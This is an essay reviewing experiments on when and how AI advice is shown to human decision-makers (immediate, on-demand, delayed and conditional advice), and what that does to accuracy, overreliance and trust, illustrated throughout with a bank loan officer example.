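*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested the effect of restricting people's choices to those offered by an imperfect AI. People labelled images, and the AI narrowed the possible labels to a set that sometimes left out the right one. The strict version of the system required people to choose from the set, while the lenient version let them choose any label. The strict version led to higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive settings. People using the lenient version sometimes found the right label when the set left it out, but in more cases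 they got it wrong when the set contained it.

A restriction can therefore improve accuracy even when the AI makes mistakes, if people would make more mistakes without the restriction. Neither experiment followed people through months of work, when they might start to resist. Faas and colleagues describe a case study in which loan officers entered applicants' information into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the information to influence the result. A bank that forbids its officers to overrule the model may then get worse data and less accurate recommendations.

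### Acceptance without higher trust

In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tested whether trust differs between an AI that gives a recommendation and one that only helps people evaluate the evidence. In their preregistered experiment, 99 people judged whether social media posts contained misinformation. Each person judged five posts with each of two versions of a chatbot, in random order. One version opened with a verdict, such as that the post probably contained misinformation. The other said there were many opinions about the post and asked how it could help.

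| Measure | With recommendations | With evaluative support | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 82% | 76% | Yes |
| Messages sent per post | 1.14 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Trust, from 1 to 6 | 4.10 | 4.01 | No |
| Traceability, from 1 to 6 | 3.87 | 3.75 | No |

Traceability is how well people feel they can follow the way the system processes information. With recommendations, people got about one more answer right in every 17 posts and asked the chatbot fewer questions. Trust differed by only 0.09 points, about a tenth of the typical spread between people's ratings, so if recommendations do increase trust, the effect in this task was probably small. The versions were also fairly similar, since they differed only in the opening message and people could presumably ask the evaluative version for its verdict.

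This is one experiment, and participants used each version for only five posts, so it can't rule out that trust grows over months. But it shows that immediate advice can change what people do without clearly changing how much they say they trust it. If a bank's officers agree with the model more often after it starts showing "decline" at once, the bank should not conclude that they trust it more, because they may be anchored by the advice or in a hurry.

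People sometimes accept advice that contradicts their own reading of a case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors in training, participants classified breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow a wrong estimate from the AI. They may have trusted the AI's estimate more than their own classification, or felt safer going along with it.

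Simply accepting the AI's advice can still be sensible if the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose the bank's model is right about 90 of 100 applications. An officer who overrules it 12 times and is right in 4 of those cases makes 86 correct decisions, fewer than the 90 from accepting everything. An officer who overrules it 5 times and is right in 4 makes 93. Even an officer who is less accurate than the model overall can be right in most disagreements by using information the model lacks, such as that the applicant's main customer has just gone bankrupt.

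*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who started with an AI's opinion made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

When the AI is rarely wrong, the harm from accepting its errors can be small compared with the benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Adopting an AI error made pathologists less accurate in only 12 observations (0.2%). In the trial's first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI as without it.

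## Advice shown only when the person asks

On-demand advice lets people judge a case before the AI's answer can influence them, but they can also miss advice that would have corrected a mistake. Which effect matters more depends largely on when people ask.

### From reading the case to weighing the answer

A loan officer who can press a button to see a model's advice first reads the file and leans towards approving or declining the loan. The officer then judges how likely that decision is to be right and, if unsure, whether the advice is worth the effort of requesting it. After requesting it, the officer still has to weigh the advice against their own judgment.

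A mistake about one's own certainty can undo the benefit of the whole arrangement. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the officer would adopt whatever it recommends. On a case where the officer has a 60% chance of being right alone, asking adds 30 percentage points. On a case where the officer's chance is already 90%, it adds nothing. An officer who can tell these cases apart can ask about the hard ones and skip the rest at little cost. An overconfident officer may feel 95% sure about cases where they are right only 70% of the time. This officer doesn't ask, and loses 20 points on each of them. (The sum flatters the model a little, since it may also do worse on cases that people find hard.)

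People can also fail to get advice for reasons unrelated to confidence, so a missing request doesn't prove that someone felt sure. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts in a game about running a city. In some rounds, players had to take an extra step to get advice from a personal AI assistant. Some didn't try, and others tried but failed.

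On-demand advice may help for two main reasons. First, it allows independent thought, because an officer who hasn't seen a recommendation to "decline" can't anchor on it while reading the accounts. This isn't guaranteed, since the officer can ask for the advice before reading anything. Second, people may resist advice they didn't ask for.

### Resistance to unsolicited advice

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom of choice is threatened become motivated to restore it, and often want the threatened option more. He called this state *reactance*. In one of his examples, a man who often plays golf on Sundays becomes much less keen on it when his wife tells him he has to play.

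Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested whether expert advice can provoke the same response. In the first of four experiments, 130 students compared four imaginary granola bars by taste and calories. They then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars, from either a health and fitness magazine or a shopper at a taste test. The shopper's advice made no significant difference. When the magazine recommended one of the better bars, 71% of students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine advised against it.

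In the second experiment, 90 students received the magazine's advice. Some expected that they might get a sample of the bar they chose, while others expected a random one. When the magazine advised against the good bar, 95% of the first group chose it, compared with 44% of the second. Students in the first group who went against the magazine were also unusually confident, but less satisfied with the experience of choosing. In the fourth experiment, which used cars and a car magazine's advice, 92% of the students most prone to reactance chose the car the magazine advised against, compared with about half of the less reactant students.

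In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the theory behind these results on 955 participants' responses to advice from other people and found that it fitted better than the alternatives.

None of Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students could ask for the advice, so the experiments don't show that asking would have removed the resistance. The students had also formed an opinion before the advice arrived, as people do with delayed advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann were unsure whether advice that people see from the start would feel as intrusive. Choosing a granola bar is also partly a matter of taste, whereas a loan officer who goes against a correct recommendation to decline a loan loses the bank money.

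Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, directly compared requested and unsolicited help, which the granola bar experiments did not. They asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others that ChatGPT had offered help in a pop-up message. Two more groups read the same stories with a colleague in place of ChatGPT. People found unsolicited help more threatening to their sense of being competent and independent. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, less likely to expect to use it again and less convinced that it would be useful.

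A second experiment, with 571 people, compared AI that only offers help with AI that provides it unasked. Participants found both more threatening than help they requested, with no significant difference between the two. Asking didn't remove the threat completely, since people in the first experiment found requested help from ChatGPT more threatening than requested help from a colleague. Nobody in these experiments received help, so the results describe how people expect to react. A loan officer with sixty files to finish might feel less threatened.

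### A request button among three designs that make people think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment to include on-demand advice. The experiment tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they accept advice. Doctors use versions of this without AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

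The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so a guess would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

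Each participant worked with two designs, chosen at random, and judged 12 meals with each after a practice question. There were six designs in the analysis:

| Design | When participants saw the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|
| No AI | Never |
| Explanation | At once, with the estimated change in carbohydrates and flavour |
| Uncertainty | At once, with the same explanation and a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
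| On demand | After pressing a button |
| Update | After giving a first answer, which they could then change |
| Wait | After 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image |

The explanation and uncertainty designs are both immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues combined the other three designs with an AI into a single cognitive forcing group, and their main results compare these two groups:

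| Measure | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

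When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing removed the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with immediate advice, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Over all meals, the two groups with an AI did not differ significantly. Both removed the right ingredient for just under 60% of the meals, while copying the AI every time would have achieved 75%. People followed too many wrong suggestions and ignored too many right ones, and cognitive forcing mainly helped with the first problem.

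### What the three designs did to trust

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The evidence is mostly correlational. People who rated trust and preference lower performed better when the AI was wrong, and people who trusted the AI more were more likely to remove its wrong ingredient. Trust didn't significantly predict whether people followed the AI's correct suggestions.

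On average, trust was 0.19 points lower with cognitive forcing and the wish to use the system was 0.16 points lower, but neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions, a stronger claim than these ratings support. The same article quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra mental effort more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that require it.

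Other demanding designs have reduced trust more clearly. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people reported less trust and comfort with systems that required their feedback or showed them reflective questions than with one that gave them plain text explanations. Because a request button doesn't require this extra work, it could well reduce trust less, or even increase it.

The effect also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a high half and a low half. In the high half, trust fell significantly, from 3.89 with immediate advice to 3.56 with cognitive forcing, and so did the wish to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. In the low half, trust was 3.93 in both conditions.

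The people who liked forcing less also seemed to gain more from it. When the AI was wrong, the half who enjoyed thinking more got both choices right 2% of the time with immediate advice and 11% with forcing. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement. Buçinca and colleagues therefore worry that such designs will widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. But the two halves improved by similar amounts on the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The half who enjoyed thinking more got it right 8% of the time with immediate advice and 29% with forcing, and the other half went from 9% to 26%.

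Later work has had mixed results with cognitive forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested showing people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. When people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected text, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly with participants low in need for cognition.

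### What this says about the button alone

Buçinca and colleagues don't report separate results for the button that shows advice on request, so their study doesn't prove that on-demand advice reduces overreliance. They do report that the three forcing designs, including the button, didn't differ significantly in performance or ratings. This is weak evidence that the button worked as well as the other two, because each design with an AI had only about 44 participants on average, and a comparison of groups this small could miss a considerable difference.

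People with the button could finish a meal without ever seeing the suggestion, whereas people who had to wait for it or give their own answer first always saw it eventually. If many people with the button skipped the suggestions, they would have followed fewer wrong ones simply because they hadn't seen them, even if they thought no harder than anyone else. Their trust ratings would also have been partly about advice they had never read.

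### Asking for advice and asking for details

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, tested the button on its own and counted how often people used it. Eighty people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men, as a border guard does with a passport. They knew that the AI could be wrong but not that it was right for 92.5% of the pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer appeared immediately, and for the other half, people could press a key to see it. They got no feedback on their answers.

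People asked for advice in 26.5% of the trials where they had the option. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between immediate and on-demand advice, but this hides several differences that nearly cancel out. Converting the odds that Kokje and colleagues report into percentages gives the approximate chance that a typical participant would judge a typical pair correctly:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
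|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 96% | 69% |
| On-demand advice, person asked | 97% | 62% |
| On-demand advice, person did not ask | 94% | 81% |

People who asked for the AI's advice followed it more often than people who saw it immediately. This helped them when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they may have done a little worse than people who saw the advice immediately, but the difference wasn't significant. People who didn't ask weren't exposed to the AI's mistakes, but they also got no help correcting their own.

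The 94% is the closest this experiment comes to showing the harm one would expect from overconfidence. In these cases, people could have seen a correct answer by pressing a key, but they made more mistakes than when the answer was already on the screen. Some were probably sure of their wrong answers. But Kokje and colleagues didn't measure confidence in this experiment, so others may have had doubts and wanted to finish the 160 pairs faster.

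Across trials with and without a request, the button lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on the 148 pairs that the AI judged correctly. It raised accuracy by six or seven points on the 12 that the AI judged incorrectly, although that gain was not significant. On-demand advice might improve overall accuracy if the AI made more mistakes. With a nearly perfect AI, a person who doesn't ask for advice is more likely to miss a correction.

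In the next experiment, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, and the button revealed a percentage rating of how similar the two faces were. The AI called any pair above 60% a match. People asked for the rating in only 12.6% of trials. After asking, they followed the AI less than people who saw the rating immediately, and they made more mistakes when the AI was right. They did slightly better when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant, so the paper's claim that on-demand ratings reduced overreliance is somewhat overstated.

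Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for details when they are sceptical. For example, a loan officer who can't choose between "approve" and "decline" asks for the model's recommendation and usually accepts it. An officer who has been shown a recommendation to decline and thinks it looks wrong opens the details to check it, but is already inclined to overrule the model.

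The request rates fit this explanation. People asked for the similarity rating in 12% of trials when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which answers to doubt. The rating did little to resolve their doubts. People could tell from a rating of 64% that the AI was close to its cut-off, but not which features of the faces it had compared.

### Explanations behind a button

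People who ask for details don't always rely on the AI less. Papenkordt (2024), in *Navigating Transparency*, studied on-demand explanations in an object classification task. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary, people who asked for an explanation relied on the AI more, rejecting less of its correct advice but accepting as much of its wrong advice as before. Papenkordt's explanations described features of the object in words or gave the AI's certainty as a number. Sceptics who ask for an explanation may accept the AI's view if they get a plausible reason, but probably not if they get only a similarity score.

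Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, compared automatic and on-demand explanations on the website of a fictitious insurance company. An AI recommended a car insurance policy to 235 people, with an explanation of either 53 or 398 words. Half of them saw the explanation automatically, and the other half had a button labelled "Read the explanation".

The button made people feel more in control of the explanation, but it didn't make them feel they understood the AI better. When the explanation appeared automatically, people rated their understanding at 3.88 for the long version and 3.62 for the short one. With the button, they rated it at 3.59 for the long version and 3.64 for the short one, so the extra 345 words didn't raise the rating. Nizette and colleagues think that people who control the display may feel more burdened by the information. A simpler possibility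 is that some people never opened the explanation, so its length couldn't affect them.

People who felt they understood the AI better also considered it more competent and honest, two common components of trust. If people leave explanations unread because they have to press a button to see them, the button might therefore lower trust indirectly. But Nizette and colleagues didn't directly test whether the button changed trust, and Kokje and colleagues didn't measure trust in either of their experiments with a button. It is plausible that people trust an AI more when they can choose whether to see its advice, but this is still mostly untested.

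### Does asking cause reliance or reveal doubt?

People who asked for advice in the face-matching experiment relied on it more. Asking may have increased their reliance, since people who make the effort to get advice may feel committed to using it, or may resent it less because they chose to get it. Alternatively, the people who asked may simply have been the ones in doubt. This is the selection effect that makes agreement on requested cases a poor measure of reliance.

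Together, Kokje and colleagues' two experiments favour doubt over commitment as the explanation. If pressing a key made people feel committed to the AI, they should also have followed it more after asking for the similarity rating, but they followed it less. The experiments differed in the kind of doubt that would lead someone to press the key. The analysis accounts for each pair's average difficulty and each participant's average skill, but it can't account for a particular person finding a particular pair hard.

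Harari and Amir's experiments suggest the opposite. They randomly assigned who would imagine asking for help, so the people who asked weren't more doubtful than the rest, yet people still resisted unsolicited help more. Asking may well affect how people feel about advice, while doubt explains most of what they do with it. However, the scenarios were imaginary, and the help was joint work on a presentation, not a judgment that could be right or wrong.

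An experiment could separate the two by measuring doubt before anyone asks for advice. For each file, loan officers would record a first answer, how sure they are, and how much they want to see the model's recommendation. The researchers would then randomly assign the file to show the recommendation either automatically or only if the officer presses a button. They would compare files where officers were equally unsure and equally keen to see the advice, including those where the officer had the button but didn't press it.

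Suppose that officers who want advice switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements when it appears automatically. If they also switch in 60% when they must press a button to see it, asking only reveals their doubt. If they switch in 75%, having to ask makes them more likely to switch. A trust question after each file would show whether their stated trust also rises.

The system could also withhold the recommendation on some files after an officer asks for it. This would measure how well officers do without help on the cases where they want it, the baseline that the face-matching experiment lacks. Officers who don't ask need a similar test, in which the system shows them the recommendation anyway on a random sample of files. This would measure how many of their confident answers were wrong and whether they would have followed the advice.

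The weakness of this design is that writing down a first answer, such as "approve", may make an officer more reluctant to change it. The on-demand advice then becomes partly delayed advice. Comparing these officers with a group who have the button but record no first answer would show how large this effect is, because any difference in requests or final decisions would come from the recording itself.

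## Advice shown after the person's own first decision

When advice comes after a loan officer's first decision, the officer can't anchor on the model's answer while reading the accounts, but may anchor on their own answer instead.

### One anchor in place of another

A loan officer who sees a model's 60% estimate of the chance of default from the start might settle on 50%. If the same officer writes down 40% before seeing the model's estimate, they might move only to 45%. By then, the officer has found reasons for the lower figure and will weigh the model's estimate against them. Changing the answer also means admitting a mistake, which the officer wouldn't have to do if the advice came first.

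Both effects should make people follow the AI less. If these were the only effects, delayed advice would reduce overreliance, because people would avoid anchoring on the AI's answer when it is wrong, and increase underreliance, because they would cling to their own answer when the AI is right.

One experiment with professionals partly fits this prediction. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave veterinary radiologists an AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), who summarize the study in *Not All Trust is the Same*, report that radiologists who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. Lower agreement alone doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both.

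### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested delayed advice on a much larger scale. In one task, 1,156 people estimated the chance that criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant gave estimates, in steps of 10 percentage points, for 40 real cases with known outcomes.

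Green and Chen scored every estimate as follows, with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

**score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²**

An estimate of 30% for a borrower who repaid the loan, for example, scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with immediate advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
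| People with delayed advice, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People with delayed advice, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Among participants, those with delayed advice did best in both tasks, but the model alone did better. Their lead over people with immediate advice was statistically significant but small. In the task about defendants, immediate advice closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the model, and delayed advice closed 60%.

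Surprisingly, people's first estimates, made before they saw the model's figure for that case, were clearly better than those of people who never saw the model, and almost as good as those of people who got advice immediately. The first estimates already showed more than two-thirds of the improvement over unaided people. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's estimates for earlier cases trained people to judge later ones. A loan officer might therefore benefit from delayed advice even on files where the model's answer doesn't change the decision.

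Across the designs that Green and Chen tested, average scores were higher where people matched the model's estimate more often, which makes sense because the model was more accurate than they were. The good results with delayed advice therefore probably involved more agreement with the model, so this experiment doesn't show that delay reduces reliance.

Delaying the advice also did not help people judge the model's accuracy. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the model was more accurate for some than for others. In both tasks, participants who received delayed advice tended to rate the model's accuracy higher at the end when it had done worse for them.

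Delaying the advice seemed to make people use the model more evenly across Black and white defendants. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own, immediate advice raised their estimates much more for Black defendants (an influence of 0.50, on a scale like weight of advice) than for white defendants (0.12). With delayed advice, this difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, since Green and Chen could use each person's own first estimate only when the advice was delayed. But the gap also shrank on a simpler measure, the distance between final estimates and the model's, from 2.3 percentage points with immediate advice to 0.6 with delayed advice.

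### More wrong advice accepted

Spillner and colleagues found that delaying the AI's advice increased overreliance. In their experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They used data on 15 students, including grades, family background and unpaid fees, to judge whether each was likely to graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the 15 (73% accuracy). About half of the participants saw its answer immediately, and the others saw it after recording their own. About half of each group also saw an explanation highlighting the three facts that best supported the AI's answer.

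The odds of accepting a wrong answer from the AI were about 1.6 times as high with delayed advice as with immediate advice, both with and without explanations. Overall agreement with the AI rose less, and the rise was not quite statistically significant, so delay seems to have mainly increased agreement with the AI's mistakes. However, everyone judged the same 15 students, so the result depends on just four cases.

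Neither anchor can explain this, since both should have made people follow the AI less. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had taken time over their first answer were more open to the AI's advice. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Delay had no overall effect on stated trust, which averaged 3.22 out of 5. It did change how explanations affected trust:

| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
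|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With an explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Perhaps an explanation is more convincing to people who have already worked through the case, because they can recognise their own reasons in it. This would fit another finding, that people who felt they knew enough about universities to do the task reported more trust with delayed advice, while the others reported more trust with immediate advice.

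Without explanations, delay led people to accept more wrong advice, although their trust hardly changed. People who knew less about universities trusted the AI less but relied on it just as much. This fits the weak correlation of 0.25 between trust and reliance in this experiment.

### What people do when the AI contradicts them

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how 283 people used delayed advice in the same student task. Two of the four groups appear to be the same people as in the 2026 experiment, so the results are not independent. But the results include the time people spent on each answer, which helps to show what happens after the first decision.

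People answered correctly 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. This shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed.

People who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it, with each doubling of time associated with about 18% lower odds of switching. This fits better with people growing attached to answers they had put effort into than with people being slow simply because the case was hard. Hard cases would probably have left them less sure and more likely to switch. The result is a correlation, because participants were not told how long to think.

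When the AI agreed with them, people spent about half as long on its answer as when it disagreed, and they almost never changed their minds. To check whether people were paying attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in the explanation for one easy student. The AI agreed with everyone who saw this test, and 87% of them missed the instruction.

When the AI disagreed with a person's first decision, the form of its explanation strongly affected whether they switched. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about five times as high with a bar chart and six and a half times as high with a text explanation, while highlighting made no significant difference. People without experience of AI found the texts especially persuasive, but the texts did little to help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They switched 77% of the time when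 the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

### Advice only when the AI disagrees

If people pay so little attention to an AI that agrees with them, a designer could show only the disagreements. Kokje and colleagues tested this arrangement, called conditional advice, in another of their face-matching experiments. They had 86 people judge 120 pairs of photographs: 40 without the AI, 40 with immediate advice and 40 with conditional advice. People knew that the AI could be wrong and that, with conditional advice, they would see its answer only if it differed from theirs. As before, the AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

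With conditional advice, people were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. This was not significantly better than with immediate advice, but either kind of advice was better than none. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report for conditional advice correspond to these counts:

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Did the advice appear? | Final answer | Trials |
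|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Right | 2,844 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Right | 200 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Wrong | 138 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Right | 161 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Wrong | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Wrong | 66 |

The last row shows the errors that conditional advice cannot catch. The AI was wrong in 7.5% of trials, and in 25.6% of those, the person had made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. This happened in 66 of the 3,440 trials (1.9%). These cases made up two-thirds of the 97 trials in which people ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Participants knew the rule for showing advice, so they could take the absence of a warning as confirmation.

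Showing the AI's answer every time would probably not have caught these errors, because the AI would have agreed with the people making them. A bank that wants to find the errors its officers share with the model needs a check that doesn't depend on that model. For example, a second officer could read a random sample of the files on which the first officer and the model agreed.

When the AI was wrong, people made significantly more errors with conditional advice (38% of trials) than with immediate advice (28%). Kokje and colleagues blame the blind spot, but immediate advice doesn't warn people about shared errors either. If people's first answers are a fair guide to how they would have done alone, they would have been wrong in about 26% of these trials without any advice. On that assumption, immediate advice added about 2 percentage points of error, while conditional advice added about 12,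 all from the 31 trials in which people gave up a right answer. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine face pairs, but they suggest that advice can be harder to resist when it contradicts an answer people have already given than when it is shown from the start.

### Two ways to count rejected advice

Kokje and colleagues conclude that withholding advice at first can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. Whether their data on conditional advice show this depends on which trials one counts.

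Underreliance was lower with conditional advice as a share of all trials: people rejected correct advice in 4.0% of trials, compared with 5.6% with immediate advice. But underreliance looks far higher with conditional advice when only trials in which correct advice appeared are counted. People rejected conditional advice in 138 of the 338 trials where it was correct (41%), compared with only about 6% of the 3,182 trials where immediate advice was correct.

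The 41% and the 6% are not comparable because correct conditional advice appears only when a person has just made a mistake, whereas correct immediate advice appears in every trial the AI gets right. Most of that immediate advice goes to people who would have been right anyway and lose nothing by agreeing.

A fairer comparison would count only the trials in which people would have been wrong on their own. This number is unknown for immediate advice, but the same people judged similar sets of faces, so without advice they would probably have made about 338 mistakes there too. With immediate advice, they gave a wrong answer in 192 trials, or 57% of that estimate, compared with 41% with conditional advice. By this estimate, conditional advice corrected more mistakes.

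Across all trials, people's final answers matched the AI's more often with conditional advice, whether the AI was right or wrong. This result is closer to Spillner and colleagues' than it first seems.

People's reluctance to accept the AI's advice showed more in their confidence than in their choices. They were most confident in their final answer when they had kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. When they had correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they had made a mistake.

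### The AI as a final check in sleep medicine

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople who spent seconds on each case. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals in overnight sleep recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose sleep disorders.

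Each scorer analyzed about three hours of recorded sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, the scorers saw the AI's suggested arousals from the start. For the other two, they scored each recording alone and then reviewed it with the AI as a final check. For one patient in each pair, the AI also gave explanations and showed its confidence.

Scorers with the AI tended to count too few arousals, but using it as a final check reduced this undercounting by about 24 percentage points compared with having it from the start. Timing made no significant overall difference to how accurately scorers marked individual arousals, although explanations helped much more during a final check than from the start.

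The counts may have been better because, during the final check, scorers added many arousals that the AI had suggested but removed very few of their own. With explanations, half of the scorers removed none, and without explanations, only one scorer removed any. Additions bring a low count closer to the truth even if some are mistakes. The scorers seem to have been anchored on the marks they had made, but not on their decisions to leave other moments unmarked.

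Many of the additions may have been mistakes. Kraft and colleagues also compared the scorers' work with a consensus of all the human scorings. By that standard, the final check raised the share of arousals that scorers found from 69% to 84%, but lowered the share of their marks that were correct from 51% to 44%. A score that combines the two stayed at 0.57. The counts had improved when compared with the kind of expert scorings used to train the AI, so the final check may partly have led people to score like the AI.

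The arrangements are also hard to compare because each always used the same patient's recording, and some recordings may have been easier to count. Scorers' counts were somewhat more accurate after the final check than before it, but the improvement was not significant with only eight people.

Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. One of them said it gave more confidence and speed, and it did save time. With explanations, the median time was 36 minutes when scorers had the AI from the start and 66 minutes when they used it as a final check. Without explanations, the medians were 18 and 38 minutes. Another scorer thought having the AI from the start was easier for experienced people but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". Kraft and colleagues asked about trust in the AI with and without explanations, but not at each point in the process, so the preference for early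 advice doesn't show that scorers trusted it more.

### AI summaries before and after customer reviews

Timing also matters when the AI summarises evidence without recommending a decision. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people consider buying four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. People first read the product description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the product after each step. Wang and colleagues edited the summaries to make them positive or negative, so a summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

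On a five-point scale, a summary shown before the reviews moved people's opinion of the product about 0.9 points toward the summary's view, compared with about 0.4 points when it was shown after them. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

The summary may have lost influence because people had already formed an opinion from the reviews. But someone who had just read four angry reviews of a camera also had good reason to doubt a summary claiming that customers loved it, a comparison that people who saw the summary first couldn't make yet. Reading the evidence first may therefore protect people by giving them something to check the AI against, as well as an opinion of their own.

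Everyone had already rated the product from its description, so this was not a pure test of delayed advice. There was also no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries influenced people too much or too little. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, which is another gap between what people say and what they do.

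### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Green and Chen measured accuracy, which more agreement can improve if the AI is right in most disagreements. When there are only two possible answers, how often it is right in them depends on the gap in accuracy:

**AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = *d* × (2*r* − 1)**

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and *r* is the share of those disagreements in which the AI is right. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, people's first answers were 88.3% correct, the AI was 92.5% correct, and they disagreed in 15.4% of trials, so the AI was right in 64% of disagreements. In the student task, people were 67% correct and the AI 73%. The reported agreement and switch rates imply that they disagreed about roughly 40% of the students, so the AI was right in only about 57%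 of disagreements. Switching without being able to tell good advice from bad was therefore little better than chance.

The accuracy gap can explain why extra agreement helps more in one experiment than in another. But people often don't know how accurate the AI is, so the gap can't as easily explain why delaying the advice made the radiologists agree less and the participants in the student task accept more wrong answers.

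The choice of comparison could also matter. Researchers often cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that answering first reduces overreliance, but its pooled analysis used immediate advice with explanations as the comparison. Explanations can make people accept more wrong advice, which would make any design without them look better. This can't account for the student task, where Spillner and colleagues found that delayed advice increased overreliance both with and without explanations. The radiologists also saw a confidence score, and a low score might have given them a reason to stand by their first reading.

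Effort is a more promising explanation. People in the student task often decided within seconds, and a quick guess is easy to give up. A radiologist who has studied a scan has more reason to keep their first answer. Slower first answers were also harder to change, which supports this explanation. But quick guessing would explain only why delaying the advice failed to protect people from its errors, not why they accepted more wrong advice than people who saw it immediately.

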